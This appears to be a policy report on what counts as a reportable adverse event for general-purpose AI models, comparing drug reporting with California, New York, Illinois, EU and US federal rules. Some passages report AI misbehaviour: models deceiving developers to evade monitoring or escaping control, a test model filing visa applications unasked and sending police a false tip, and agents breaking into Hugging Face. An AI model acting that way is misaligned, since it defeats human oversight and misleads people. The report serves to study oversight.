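# What Counts as a Reportable Adverse Event for General-Purpose AI Models

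## What is adverse event reporting, and why is it hard to define for a general-purpose model?

Adverse event reporting is a way to monitor a product after it goes on sale. Someone notices an unwanted outcome in a person who used the product and files a report, and an agency gathers the reports and looks for patterns. People can file a report without proving that the product caused the outcome. Drug regulators have worked this way for decades, and several governments now require similar reporting from companies that build general-purpose AI models, which can perform many tasks and go into many products. Wei and Heim (2026), in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, counted four jurisdictions with such requirements in November 2025: China, the European Union, California and South Korea. New York has since joined them.

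Drugs are the clearest example of adverse event reporting. Suppose a patient starts a new medicine and two weeks later has severe liver damage. The patient or the doctor may report it to the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) or to the manufacturer. Once the manufacturer hears of it, from any source, it has its own duty under *Postmarketing reporting of adverse drug experiences* in the eCFR, the online edition of US federal regulations. The regulation covers any adverse event associated with the use of the drug, "whether or not considered drug related", including accidental or deliberate overdose, abuse, withdrawal and failure of the drug to work.

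The company's reporting deadline depends on whether the event is serious (death, immediate danger of death, a hospital stay, lasting disability, a birth defect) and unexpected, meaning the drug's label does not list it. If the label mentions only raised liver enzymes, death of liver tissue is unexpected because it is more severe. The company has 15 calendar days to report an event that is both serious and unexpected. It reports all other events to the FDA in batches, quarterly for three years after approval and yearly after that.

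A single adverse event report proves very little, and the FDA warns users of its public database that reports may be incomplete or duplicated, that nobody has verified them, and that they cannot be used to work out how often an event occurs. In the FDA's *Understanding CDER's Postmarket Safety Surveillance Programs and Public Data*, Gerald Dal Pan, who directs surveillance at the agency's drug centre (CDER), defines an adverse event as any unexpected medical occurrence in a patient who took a medicine, and an adverse reaction as one that the medicine caused. To get from one to the other, reviewers remove duplicates, apply a uniform definition of the illness and check their suspicions against other data, including the Sentinel System, which draws on medication and diagnosis records for over 300 million people. This search for patterns is called signal detection. The FDA said in a March 2026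 release that a signal may be a cluster of events that points to an unknown risk. The agency had been processing about 6 million reports a year, on everything from vaccines to animal food.

Regulators collect adverse event reports because testing before sale misses some problems. The FDA's *The Public's Stake in Adverse Event Reporting* explains that serious problems can emerge once millions of people use a product. The American system grew out of a disaster in which more than 100 people died after taking Elixir Sulfanilamide, which its maker had sold without safety testing. Congress responded in 1938 by requiring evidence of safety, and in 1962 it required companies to report adverse reactions. *Known Unknowns and Unknown Unknowns*, by Gailmard, Spence and colleagues, recounts this history in arguing for a similar system for AI. Stanford HAI's *Adverse Event Reporting for AI* (2025) similarly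 argues that testing cannot fully anticipate how a model will behave in use, and that released models have continued to surprise their developers.

### One model, many products

In an invented but ordinary AI case, a developer trains a language model and sells access to it through an interface that lets other companies' software send text and receive replies. A pharmacy chain, the deployer, uses the model to build a website assistant that answers questions about medicines. A customer, the user, asks whether he can take two cold remedies together. Both contain paracetamol, but the assistant fails to add up the doses, and he goes to hospital with liver damage.

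The injury is the same as in the drug case, but the report is much harder to write. The hospital knows about the liver injury. The pharmacy has the conversation only if it kept a log. The developer has at most the text that passed through its interface, mixed with all its other customers' traffic, and no sign that anyone fell ill. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) argues that, in general, no single party can see every indicator of harm.

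A drug also has an intended use. The regulator approves it for particular conditions, and a report includes the dose, route and diagnosis. Both harm under normal treatment and harm after an overdose are reportable, but these details let a reviewer tell them apart. A general-purpose model has no comparable list of intended uses. The developer in the pharmacy case may sell the same model to law firms, schools and games studios, and may never have considered uses involving paracetamol.

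A drug's label determines which adverse events count as unexpected. A general-purpose model has no intended use, so there is no specification against which to judge its failures. When a language model gives a wrong dose, it is producing plausible text, much as it does when it gives the right one. Developers could write their own specifications, and many already publish usage policies and lists of known weaknesses. But then the company with the duty to report would also set the standard for what it must report.

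To interpret a count of adverse event reports, regulators need to know how many people used the product. Fifty reports of liver damage are more worrying if a thousand people took the drug than if ten million did, and the FDA can use Sentinel to estimate that number. For AI models, companies hold the usage figures and publish little. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) cites a 2024 index in which developers scored 15% on average for openness about the downstream impact of their models, their worst area. If a developer lets anyone download a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), even the developer may not know who uses it.

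It is also harder to decide who should report. The firm that holds a drug's approval must report, and a packer or distributor named on the label can meet its own duty by passing serious reports to that firm within five days. With a model, knowledge and responsibility are spread across more parties. Gailmard and colleagues note that companies that fine-tune a model (train it further on new data) can introduce new risks, for instance by weakening its safety features. Wei and Heim compare AI to farm pesticides. US pesticide reporting involves farm workers, poison control centres, doctors, laboratories, hospitals, state governments and several federal agencies, because harm can appear anywhere between the field and the dinner table.

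Drug reporting also has to deal with unclear causes. Patients take several medicines at once, and the illness under treatment may be the real cause of the event. The FDA accepts reports even when the link to the drug is very weak, and sorts out the cause later. That works because "unwanted medical occurrence after taking a drug" is already a bounded class of events. "Unwanted occurrence after using a general-purpose model" would include failed exams, lost lawsuits and failed recipes. An equally loose causal standard (the strength of link that makes an event reportable) would therefore produce too many reports for a system covering models to handle, unless something else in the definition limited which events count. There is also no agreement on how to count incidents. If one fault in one model misleads the customers of thirty pharmacies, it could count as one incident or thirty, and Sidhu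 and colleagues list this question among their open problems.

### From hazard to harm

The definition can be narrowed partly by deciding how far events must progress before they count. Wei and Heim divide this progression into stages. A hazard is a condition of the system itself, such as a tendency in the pharmacy's model to miss an ingredient that two products share. The hazard becomes a situation when the system is exposed to the outside world, as when the pharmacy puts the assistant on its website. If the assistant then gives the bad advice, the result is a near miss if a pharmacist catches it and a harm event if the customer takes the tablets and falls ill. Wei and Heim call hazards and situations "issues" and keep the word "incident" for near misses and harm events.

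The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body whose definitions others have borrowed, defines incidents differently. *Defining AI Incidents and Related Terms* (Perset and Aranda, 2024) describes an AI incident as an event or series of events in which "the development, use or malfunction of one or more AI systems" leads, directly or indirectly, to actual harm. This includes harm to people's health, the running of critical infrastructure, human rights and other legally protected rights, or property, communities or the environment. A serious incident is one that leads to death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of infrastructure, a serious violation of rights, or serious harm to property, communities or the environment. An AI hazard is an event or circumstance that could plausibly lead to an incident, a category in which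 the OECD includes near misses.

So when the pharmacist catches the bad advice, Wei and Heim would classify the case as an incident, and the OECD would classify it as a hazard. A company that had promised to report all "incidents" would have to report it under Wei and Heim's definition but not under the OECD's. Wei and Heim's division probably suits a reporting duty better, because a deadline can run from the date of an event, whereas a standing condition can be dated only by when someone noticed it.

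The OECD's terms are broad in other respects. "Use" includes misuse and use outside the intended purpose, psychological harm counts as harm to health, and small incidents can add up to a serious one. The OECD's *Name it to tame it* explains that this breadth is deliberate and lets each jurisdiction choose which incidents and hazards to address. The definitions work well enough for sorting news stories in the OECD's own incident monitor, which relies on a service that processes over 150,000 articles a day, according to the OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*. They are much less help to a compliance officer who has to decide by the end of the week whether the company must file a report.

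### Learning and accountability

How broadly to define an adverse event depends on what the reports are for. Wei and Heim reviewed reporting in nine safety-critical US industries, including nuclear power and rail. They distinguish learning (preventing future accidents) from accountability (holding someone responsible for an accident), and few systems achieve both.

A broad definition works best for learning. Near misses and odd behaviour count, a suspected link is enough, and people can report without fear of punishment. The standard example is the Aviation Safety Reporting System, which the US aviation regulator handed to NASA, which has no power over airlines. NASA removes identifying details from the reports, and the regulator cannot use them for enforcement, with certain exceptions. The system has received more than 2 million reports since 1975.

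A definition meant for accountability, by contrast, should be narrow and precise. A company that could be fined needs to know beforehand exactly what it must report, and the case against it will be stronger if there was real harm and a demonstrable link to its product. Companies may also exploit gaps in the definition. Wei and Heim cite a 2023 study by Kesari of US state laws that make firms report data breaches. Some states exempted breaches of encrypted data, and firms there did not report them even when the thieves had also taken the encryption key. States that closed the loophole saw a 13.1% drop in consumer complaints about breaches.

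If one definition serves both purposes, each can undermine the other. A developer that expects a lawsuit will interpret a broad phrase as narrowly as it can, and the agency will lose the weak, early reports it might have learned from. The drug rule avoids part of this problem because a report is not an admission that the drug caused the harm, and the company may go on denying it. Companies are penalized for not reporting, since the FDA can withdraw a drug's approval if the company fails to keep records and file reports. How much of this would work for general-purpose models is uncertain. They have no comparable approval for a US agency to withdraw, and Wei and Heim doubt that AI developers, which compete fiercely, would cooperate as the airlines did. When the US railroad regulator copied the aviation scheme, only 23 of 800 railroads took part.

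The policy goal is one of seven dimensions in Wei and Heim's framework for designing a reporting system. The right-hand column below shows where each dimension bears on what is reportable.

| Dimension | Options | Bearing on what is reportable |
|---|---|---|
| Policy goal | Safety learning; accountability | Indirect: affects how broad the definition can be |
| Actors submitting and receiving reports | Users, victims, third parties, companies, employees, governments | Indirect: people can report only what they can see |
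| Type of incident | Safety, rights, security | Direct |
| Level of risk materialisation | Hazard, situation, near miss, harm event | Direct |
| Enforcement | Voluntary; mandatory | Indirect: mandates generally cover severe harm |
| Anonymity of reporters | Open, confidential, anonymous | None |
| Post-reporting actions | Information sharing, disclosure, audit, regulatory action | None |

Wei and Heim's table has no separate row for the strength of the causal link or the severity of the harm, though they discuss severity under mandatory reporting. They also do not propose a legal definition. A drafter could invite reports of anything, list the reportable types of event, or set thresholds by outcome, system behaviour or breach of procedure, and Wei and Heim consider it unclear which of these suits AI.

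### The California Report

California's advisers faced the same difficulty ahead of expected legislation. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, a bill on the most capable AI models, in September 2024 and then convened a working group, according to the law-firm blog Inside Global Tech. In the group's final report, published in June 2025, Bommasani and colleagues called adverse event reporting a "critical first step" toward using evidence to weigh the costs and benefits of regulation. They put the definition of a reportable event first among the obstacles.

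Nobody knows the full range of what frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models, can do. Reporting criteria therefore have to be broad enough to cover unforeseen risks but specific enough that an agency can use the reports it receives. Bommasani and colleagues recommend that an agency start with narrow criteria "built around a tightly defined set of harms", review the reports often, and revise the criteria as evidence comes in, because overly inclusive criteria in other fields have risked "drowning signal in noise". They favour compulsory reports from developers and voluntary ones from users, with both going to agencies that know the relevant field. Gailmard and colleagues, several of whom also worked on the California Report, propose a similar two-tier arrangement.

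Starting with a narrow list of reportable events gives up part of a benefit that Bommasani and colleagues see in reporting, that regulators can learn of harms without listing them in advance. Reviewing the reports will reveal a new kind of harm only if someone had a way to report it, so finding harms outside the list depends heavily on the voluntary channel. They also suggest that a developer might be exempted from mandatory reporting if it tests its model well before release and publishes a summary, which is in tension with the argument that testing misses things. Three months later, California enacted SB 53, which requires frontier developers to report and gives the public a channel for reporting.

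Any law of this kind has to settle four questions, and whether the pharmacy case is reportable depends on all of them. The first is who must have caused the harm: the developer, the pharmacy that put the model to this use, or the customer who didn't read the packets. The second is whether harm must have occurred, or whether advice that the pharmacist caught in time would also count. The third is whether the law covers problems found in testing, since the developer's own staff might have found the dosing fault a month before release. The fourth is how severe the harm must be, which in this case means deciding whether damage to one customer's liver is enough.

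## What must developers report under current law?

California is the only US state with a reporting duty for frontier developers already in force. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53, took effect on 1 January 2026. New York and Illinois have copied its definition of a reportable event into laws that start to apply on 1 January 2027. The European Union has an older and much broader rule. Since October 2026 the White House has also demanded that AI companies disclose incidents, but it has not defined "incident". None of the state laws would require a report about the pharmacy customer's liver. The EU rule might require one, and a developer that follows the EU's code of practice would have 15 days to file it.

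### California's four kinds of incident

SB 53 applies to frontier developers, defined as those who have trained or started to train a general-purpose model using more than 10^26 computing operations, including any later fine-tuning. They must report every "critical safety incident". The act lists four kinds, three of which require that someone was harmed.

| Kind of critical safety incident | Harm that must have occurred |
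|---|---|
| Unauthorised access to a model's weights, or someone altering them or copying them out | Death or bodily injury |
| A catastrophic risk materialises | Harm, probably on the scale that defines a catastrophic risk |
| Loss of control of a model | Death or bodily injury |
| A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring | None, but the behaviour must show a materially higher catastrophic risk |

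"Bodily injury" has no minimum severity or number of victims. A developer must report a loss of control that leads to even one broken arm.

The numbers for catastrophic risk are far higher. It means a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's work with a frontier model will "materially contribute" to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage. All of this must come from a single incident, in which the model does one of the following:

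- gives expert-level help in making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carries out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, with no meaningful human oversight;
- evades the control of its developer or user.

The act excludes three sources of risk. The first is information that anyone could find in much the same form somewhere other than a foundation model (the act's term for a general-purpose model). The second is lawful activity by the federal government. The third is harm from a model combined with other software, if the model did not materially contribute to the harm. The act also does not count a fall in a company's share price as property damage.

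These limits leave out some large harms. If a criminal gang directs a model step by step through an attack on a hospital network, the attack has human oversight, so it probably falls outside the list regardless of how many patients die. If bad dosing advice from a model makes sixty pharmacy customers ill one at a time over a year, their illnesses are not a single incident, and bad dosing advice is not on the list.

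The wording is also unclear about harm that falls short of a catastrophe. Suppose a model helps someone release a pathogen that could have killed thousands, and three people die before doctors contain it. On a strict reading, the catastrophic risk has not materialised, because the act defines it as a risk of more than 50 casualties. On a looser reading, the three deaths are harm that came from that risk. Courts must construe the act liberally to achieve its purposes, which favours the looser reading, but a developer deciding whether to file a report has an obvious reason to prefer the strict one.

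Under the injury condition, a developer that discovers a theft of its model weights the day it happens doesn't have to report it to the state until someone is hurt as a result, when the report is of little use. By then the model is running on the thief's computers, where the developer can't see what it does. The developer would know it had to report only if it learned of an injury and connected it to the stolen weights.

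The clause on deception, by contrast, requires no injury, so it can cover early warnings, but it has other conditions. The model must deceive the developer, not just a user or deployer. The deception must also serve to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring, and it must happen outside an evaluation "designed to elicit this behavior". It is debatable whether that exception covers evaluations designed to measure something else, such as the July 2026 cybersecurity test during which OpenAI's agents broke into the model-sharing platform Hugging Face.

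In its findings, the California Legislature said one reason for reporting was to let the government respond if dangerous capabilities emerged in frontier models. Reporting clearly serves that purpose for only one of the four kinds of incident, deception. For the other three, the government mostly learns about a capability after it has injured someone.

### Filing a report in California

A frontier developer must report a critical safety incident to the Governor's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of "discovering" it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, the developer must tell a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. The 24-hour rule applies only to critical safety incidents, so a model that puts lives in immediate danger triggers neither deadline if it has not yet hurt anyone, deceived its developer or otherwise met the definition.

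The report can be short, but it must include the date, the reasons the event qualifies, a plain description, and whether the event was associated with the developer's internal use of the model. SB 53 does not require the developer to identify the deployer, describe the product the model was running in, or estimate how many people use it. An agency that wanted to compare reports across models, as the FDA does across drugs, would have to collect those facts separately. Developers may amend a report as they learn more, and the act encourages them to report incidents involving smaller models too.

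Large frontier developers, those with more than $500 million in annual revenue, face a penalty of up to $1 million per violation for not reporting, and only the Attorney General can sue for it. Smaller companies that train frontier models have the same duty to report but face no fine under the act if they fail to do so.

Members of the public can also file reports. Cal OES's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)*, the emergency office's page for the scheme, links to a confidential portal for both developers and the public. A hospital or pharmacy chain could use it but has no duty to. The portal is for critical safety incidents, so the public's reports must meet the same narrow definition as developers' reports, which makes the portal less useful for finding harms nobody foresaw. The office must review developers' reports but may choose whether to review the public's.

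Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule they set, large frontier developers must also send the office a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from their internal use of frontier models. The state could therefore learn about a dangerous capability that has not hurt anyone. However, developers decide what to assess, and the summaries cover risk assessments rather than events.

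All these reports are exempt from California's public records law. Starting on 1 January 2027, the office must publish an annual summary of the incidents it has reviewed, without identifying details. The act also requires a yearly review of the definitions of frontier model, frontier developer and large frontier developer. It does not require one for the definition of a critical safety incident, although Bommasani and colleagues had advised the state to revise its reporting criteria as evidence came in.

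### How the definition narrowed

Earlier bills in California and New York would have required developers to report a theft of model weights even if no one had been hurt. California's SB 1047, which Governor Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have given developers 72 hours to tell the Attorney General about any incident that demonstrably increased the risk of a critical harm. The incident could be a model acting on its own in a way no user had requested, the theft or escape of its weights, a critical failure of technical or administrative controls, or unauthorised use of the model to cause or enable critical harm.

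New York legislators used almost the same list in the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), known as the RAISE Act. Its original version required large developers to report each "safety incident" within 72 hours. The term covered any known critical harm, meaning at least 100 deaths or serious injuries or at least $1 billion in damage, through a weapon of mass destruction or a model's autonomous criminal conduct. It also covered four kinds of event in which nobody had to suffer harm:

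- a model autonomously doing something other than what a user requested;
- theft, accidental release, escape or malicious use of a model's weights, or unauthorised access to them;
- critical failure of a technical or administrative control;
- unauthorised use of a model.

Each of these four counted only if it gave "demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm". This condition spared developers from reporting every web search an agent ran without being asked, but it required them to judge within three days whether an odd event made a disaster on the scale of 100 deaths more likely. Two honest compliance officers could easily disagree about that, but they would seldom disagree about whether someone is in hospital. The later definition is therefore easier to apply, but it excludes most of the early warnings.

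California's SB 53 also began with a broader trigger. In July 2025, Carnegie Endowment (2025) compared the bills then before the two legislatures and found similar triggers in both, including unauthorised access to model weights. An analysis by the California State Assembly put the draft's threshold for catastrophic risk at more than 100 deaths or $1 billion in damage. By the time Newsom signed the bill on 29 September, unauthorised access to weights counted only if it resulted in death or bodily injury, and the casualty threshold for catastrophic risk had dropped to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries. A second analysis, which Assembly staff wrote in September for legislators about to vote, described the bill as much narrower than SB 1047 and "very light-touch".

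SB 53's whistleblower protections retain part of a wider definition of a critical safety incident. Under this definition, an incident can involve any foundation model, regardless of the computing power used to train it, and unauthorised access to weights also counts if it results in property damage. The definition determines which employees the law protects, namely those responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of such incidents, but it does not expand what the company must report. An employee could therefore be protected because their job covers incidents that the employer does not have to report.

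According to Route Fifty's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs* (2025), Governor Kathy Hochul opened negotiations over New York's RAISE Act with a text nearly identical to California's SB 53, and legislators won back a few stronger provisions. The resulting amendment, the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), became law in March 2026. It replaced the act's "safety incident" with California's "critical safety incident," defined in the same words.

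The amendment changed several other things that affect reporting:

| | RAISE Act as first passed | RAISE Act as amended |
|---|---|---|
| Weights stolen, nobody hurt | Reportable if it shows a higher risk of critical harm | Not reportable |
| Controls fail, nobody hurt | Reportable on the same condition | Reportable only if the model deceived its developer and the other conditions for deception apply |
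| Mass-harm threshold | 100 or more deaths or serious injuries, or at least $1 billion | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion |
| Smaller models trained on a frontier model's output | Covered if training cost over $5 million | No separate rule |
| Maximum penalty | $10 million, then $30 million | $1 million, then $3 million |
| Deadline | 72 hours | 72 hours |

The original also contained a test for when a developer is responsible for harm that someone else caused using the model, but the amendment removed it.

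### New York and Illinois from January 2027

New York kept its shorter deadline. A frontier developer must report a critical safety incident within 72 hours of determining that one has occurred, or of learning enough to form a reasonable belief that one has. In California, a developer that suspects its model played a part in an injury could argue that it has not "discovered" an incident until its investigation ends. New York's wording rules out that argument because the 72 hours start once the developer has grounds for a reasonable belief.

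Under New York's law, developers report to a new office within the Department of Financial Services. The office can add reporting requirements by regulation if it finds that they would improve safety and transparency. In principle, it could use that power to ask for information about some near misses without new legislation. SB 53 gives California's emergency office no comparable power.

Illinois followed on 6 July 2026, when Governor JB Pritzker signed its law, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini. Most of it takes effect on 1 January 2027. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* has the same four kinds of incident, numerical thresholds and exclusions as the other two states' laws. Developers must report to both the state's emergency management agency and its Attorney General within 72 hours of forming a reasonable belief that an incident has occurred.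 Imminent danger brings a 24-hour deadline, as in the other two states. Illinois also requires a yearly independent audit of large frontier developers, starting in 2028. The auditors will check compliance with the section on safety frameworks, which must describe how the company identifies and responds to critical safety incidents. They will therefore review the procedure for finding incidents, though not necessarily individual decisions not to report.

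The three states define an incident the same way, so the practical difference for a developer is the reporting deadline. George Washington University's Regulatory Studies Center expects many frontier companies to follow the strictest common standard wherever their customers are. If so, 72 hours will replace 15 days for most incidents, including those in California. The centre also points to a draft bill in Congress by Representatives Trahan and Obernolte, which would turn the states' approach into a single federal framework and override other state law. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, likewise describes a consensus forming around these state laws, despite federal opposition. But that consensus is mainly about making companies publish and follow safety frameworks. Two of the three legislatures took their incident definition from the first,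 so their agreement is weak evidence that the definition is good.

### The EU's serious incident

In the EU, a single death or serious injury is enough to count as a serious incident. Article 55(1)(c) of the EU AI Act, which has applied since 2 August 2025, covers providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk". The Act presumes that a model poses such risk if its training used more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the figure in the American laws. These providers must track, document and report relevant information about serious incidents and possible corrective measures "without undue delay". They report to the AI Office, which is part of the European Commission, and, where appropriate, to national authorities.

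Under Article 3(49), an incident involving an AI system, or a malfunction of one, is serious if it "directly or indirectly leads to" one of these outcomes:

- a person's death, or serious harm to a person's health;
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure;
- a breach of obligations under EU law that protect fundamental rights;
- serious harm to property or the environment.

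The definition of a serious incident does not list dangerous behaviours. The model need not have acted on its own, and an indirect link to the harm is enough. A recruitment tool that unlawfully screens out older applicants could qualify without injuring anyone. But the harm must have happened, so if a pharmacist catches a model's bad advice about paracetamol before it causes harm, there is no serious incident.

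Article 3(49) concerns AI systems, but Article 55 binds the makers of models. Under the Act, a model becomes part of a system only when someone adds other components, such as a user interface. In the pharmacy case, the system is the pharmacy chain's website assistant, and the developer supplied the model. Article 55 requires the developer to report "serious incidents" but does not specify whose systems this covers.

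On a narrow reading, the developer must report only incidents in systems it runs itself, such as its own chatbot, which would exclude most of the ways people use a general-purpose model. On a wide reading, it must report any serious incident in any product that contains its model, including products it doesn't know about. Recital 115, in the Act's preamble, says the duty arises when the development or use of the model "causes" a serious incident. This ties the duty to the model, whoever owns the system, but "causes" sounds stricter than "directly or indirectly leads to", and a recital can guide the interpretation of an article but cannot replace it.

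The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, gives a more workable answer for companies that sign it. Signing is voluntary, and a developer that declines must show in some other way that it complies with the Act. Under the Code the clock starts when the developer becomes aware that its model was involved in the incident, and a reasonable suspicion of a causal link is enough. The time allowed depends on the harm:

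| Outcome | Deadline for the initial report |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of weights or a model copying out its own weights | 5 days |
| Death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, breach of fundamental-rights obligations, or serious harm to property or the environment | 15 days |

The developer must then update its report on an unresolved incident at least every four weeks and file a final report within 60 days of resolving it. It may combine similar incidents that occur close together, which partly settles whether one dosing fault at thirty pharmacies counts as one incident or thirty. The Code also expects developers to look for incidents in sources such as news reports and incident databases, and to tell deployers and users how to report incidents to them. Otherwise, a developer could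 remain unaware that its model was involved, and the reporting deadline would never begin to run.

Cybersecurity breaches do not clearly fit the Act's definition. Someone can steal a model's weights without any AI system malfunctioning, and it is not obvious that the theft causes any harm on the Act's list, unless losing a trade secret counts as serious harm to property. The Code nevertheless sets a five-day deadline for reporting such a theft. The Code cannot expand the Act's requirements, so signatories have in effect agreed to report thefts that a non-signatory could argue it may keep private. In California, the same theft would not have to be reported until it led to an injury.

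The Code does not require developers to report a near miss on its own. But when they report a serious incident, they must include any related patterns from their monitoring of the model after release, and the Code gives individual or aggregate data on near misses as an example. In the pharmacy case, the AI Office might therefore learn of forty earlier occasions on which a pharmacist stepped in, but only if a customer later went to hospital.

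An EU report must contain much more than a Californian one. It must identify the victims or the affected group, the chain of events and the model involved, give the evidence of the model's involvement, describe the developer's response, and eventually analyze the root cause, including the model's inputs and outputs. The Commission has issued a template for these reports. In a case like the pharmacy's, the developer could not complete the template without help from the deployer and the hospital.

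### The White House demand and the voluntary practices

On 9 October 2026 the White House's Super Intelligence Force told AI companies that they "must immediately disclose incidents involving their models". (Federal agencies now use "super intelligence", or SI, for what most people call AI.) The demand followed a disclosure by Anthropic. *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate* (Curi, Caputo and Fried, 2026) reported that one of the company's models in testing had submitted 20 visa applications through the State Department's public website, and that an Anthropic model had sent Philadelphia police a false tip about a homicide. The State Department processed none of the applications, and an official said nobody had hacked its systems.

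On those facts, California would probably not have required a report. Nobody died or was injured, the damage was far below $1 billion, and nothing in the account suggests that the model was deceiving Anthropic. The task force nonetheless called disclosure "a critical national security obligation" and warned that it would not tolerate delay. Anthropic had found the incidents in late September and told the task force on 9 October. That might have met California's 15-day deadline, had it applied, but not New York's 72-hour deadline.

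It isn't clear how binding the demand is. The statement does not define an incident, set a minimum severity or limit the duty to models above a certain size. It cites a memorandum of understanding between the government and the leading developers, but Curi and colleagues note that it did not explain what would happen to a company that did not comply. A developer that took the statement literally would report every unwanted output, since each is arguably an incident involving its model. Companies will have to guess which events the government cares about. A week later, Stan (2026) reported in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* that the task force had begun work and was telling laboratories to report incidents.

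The same day, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) published a document that does contain a definition, *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026). It sets out ten voluntary practices for organisations that train or evaluate highly capable AI agents, which are models that can use software tools to act on their own. The last three practices are to coordinate with affected parties, notify the government and share information publicly. Townsend (2026), in *US Agencies Detail Incident Response Practices for Rogue AI Agents*, described the guidance as practices for dealing with "rogue" agents.

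The document's central term is "SI control incident", an event in which an agent's significant, uninstructed actions compromise the policies, controls or security measures that its operator uses to keep it within its task or under human oversight. "Uninstructed" means that neither the operator nor an attacker directed the action, so the definition excludes cases where an agent follows a hacker's hidden instructions, even if it does the same damage.

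This definition is close in scope to the original RAISE Act's. It doesn't require anyone to be harmed, and it treats an incident as a departure from what the operator allowed, which provides a standard that a general-purpose model otherwise lacks. The visa applications would probably qualify if nobody had told the model to send them. The pharmacy's bad advice would not, because the assistant was doing what its operator set it up to do, but doing it badly. Developers decide what counts as "significant", and the practices are voluntary, so the NIST, NSA and CISA document does not by itself legally require any company to report these incidents.

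All three states allow a developer to comply with their incident rules by following a federal law, regulation or guidance document that the state has designated, if its reporting standards are substantially equivalent to the state's or stricter. A developer that chooses this route and then fails to follow the federal document violates state law. A state could in principle designate guidance like the October practices, but equivalence would be hard to argue because the practices impose no obligations. Illinois would also require independent audits on similar terms, and New York would still require copies of the reports.

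Federal officials are also considering reports from victims. *Trump AI task force targets AI-powered cyberattack reporting* (Constantin, 2026) says that the task force discussed in November how to get critical sectors to report AI-powered cyberattacks. The law behind the sharing of such information was due to expire the following month. Such reports could cover attacks in which a criminal directs the model, which the state definitions largely leave out. How developers, deployers and users should divide the work remains unsettled. NIST's notice about a May workshop, *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026), lists clarifying their responsibilities as future work.

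### China and South Korea

China's 2023 interim measures on generative AI require a provider that discovers illegal content to stop it, correct the model and report to the authorities, even if no one has been injured. Separate cybersecurity rules, in force since November 2025, require network operators to report more serious incidents within hours.

South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026, requires companies whose systems exceed a computing threshold to monitor and respond to safety incidents and to submit the results of their risk management to the science ministry. The act itself sets no deadline in hours or days for reporting a particular incident, so its reporting requirement is closer to California's periodic risk summaries than to California's 15-day rule.

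### The rules side by side

The table below compares the state laws, the EU rule and the two federal documents. New York and Illinois share a column with California because only their deadlines differ.

| | California, New York, Illinois | EU AI Act and Code of Practice | White House statement | NIST, NSA and CISA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Four kinds of critical safety incident | Serious incident; the Code adds serious cybersecurity breaches | "Incidents", undefined | An agent's uninstructed actions compromise its operator's controls |
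| Causal words | "Results in", "resulting from", "causing", "materially contribute" | "Directly or indirectly leads to"; under the Code, suspicion is enough | "Involving their models" | No link to harm needed |
| Severity | One bodily injury for weights or loss of control; more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion, for catastrophic risk | One death or serious injury; serious harm of other listed kinds | None stated | "Significant" actions |
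| Near misses | Only deception of the developer | Not reportable alone; related data goes into incident reports | Not specified | Included if the agent compromised a control |
| Testing | Internal use covered; deception does not count in evaluations designed to elicit it | No express exemption, but harm through an AI system is normally needed | Not specified; the demand followed actions by a model in testing | Main subject |
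| Deadline | California 15 days; New York and Illinois 72 hours; all three 24 hours for imminent danger | "Without undue delay"; 2 to 15 days under the Code | "Immediately" | No binding deadline |

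## When is harm attributable to the model rather than the deployer or user?

When a report is due, usually nobody can tell how much of the harm came from the model, the product built on it, or the person using it. Regulators of drugs, medical devices and automated cars require companies to report when the product might be connected to a serious outcome, and the cause is worked out later. AI laws are less consistent, and some require such a strong causal link that a developer could leave out most of the harms people now sue over.

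### Reporting before anyone knows the cause

The AI Incident Database, a public archive to which anyone can submit cases, has the weakest causal standard. Sidhu and colleagues quote its definition, which covers alleged harm or near harm "where an AI system is implicated", so an allegation is enough. An archive can tolerate weak entries, but under this standard a company with a legal duty to report would have to file every time a newspaper or an angry customer blamed its model. The White House's October demand that companies report incidents "involving" their models is about as loose.

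A slightly stronger standard is that the product was in use at the time. Drug reporting works roughly this way, but the drug regulation in the eCFR makes an exception for studies that a company runs after approval. An event from such a study needs a 15-day report only if the company concludes there is a "reasonable possibility" that the drug caused it. The likely reason is that a study picks up every illness among its participants, including many that the drug didn't cause. An AI developer that scans all its users' conversations would probably also pick up many harms that its model didn't cause.

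For cars, the test is whether the automation was on. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road-safety regulator, first ordered companies to report crashes involving automated driving in 2021. The current version, NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025), took effect on 16 June 2025. It requires named manufacturers, developers and operators to report a qualifying crash if the system was engaged at any time from 30 seconds before the crash until it ended. A failed attempt to switch the system on also counts. The company must report whether the software steered badly or another driver ran a red light, even if the software handed back control two seconds before impact.

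| | Automated driving systems (Levels 3 to 5) | Driver assistance that steers and controls speed (Level 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Report within five days | Death, transport to hospital, a pedestrian, cyclist or other vulnerable road user struck, air bag deployed, vehicle towed away | The same, except for tow-aways |
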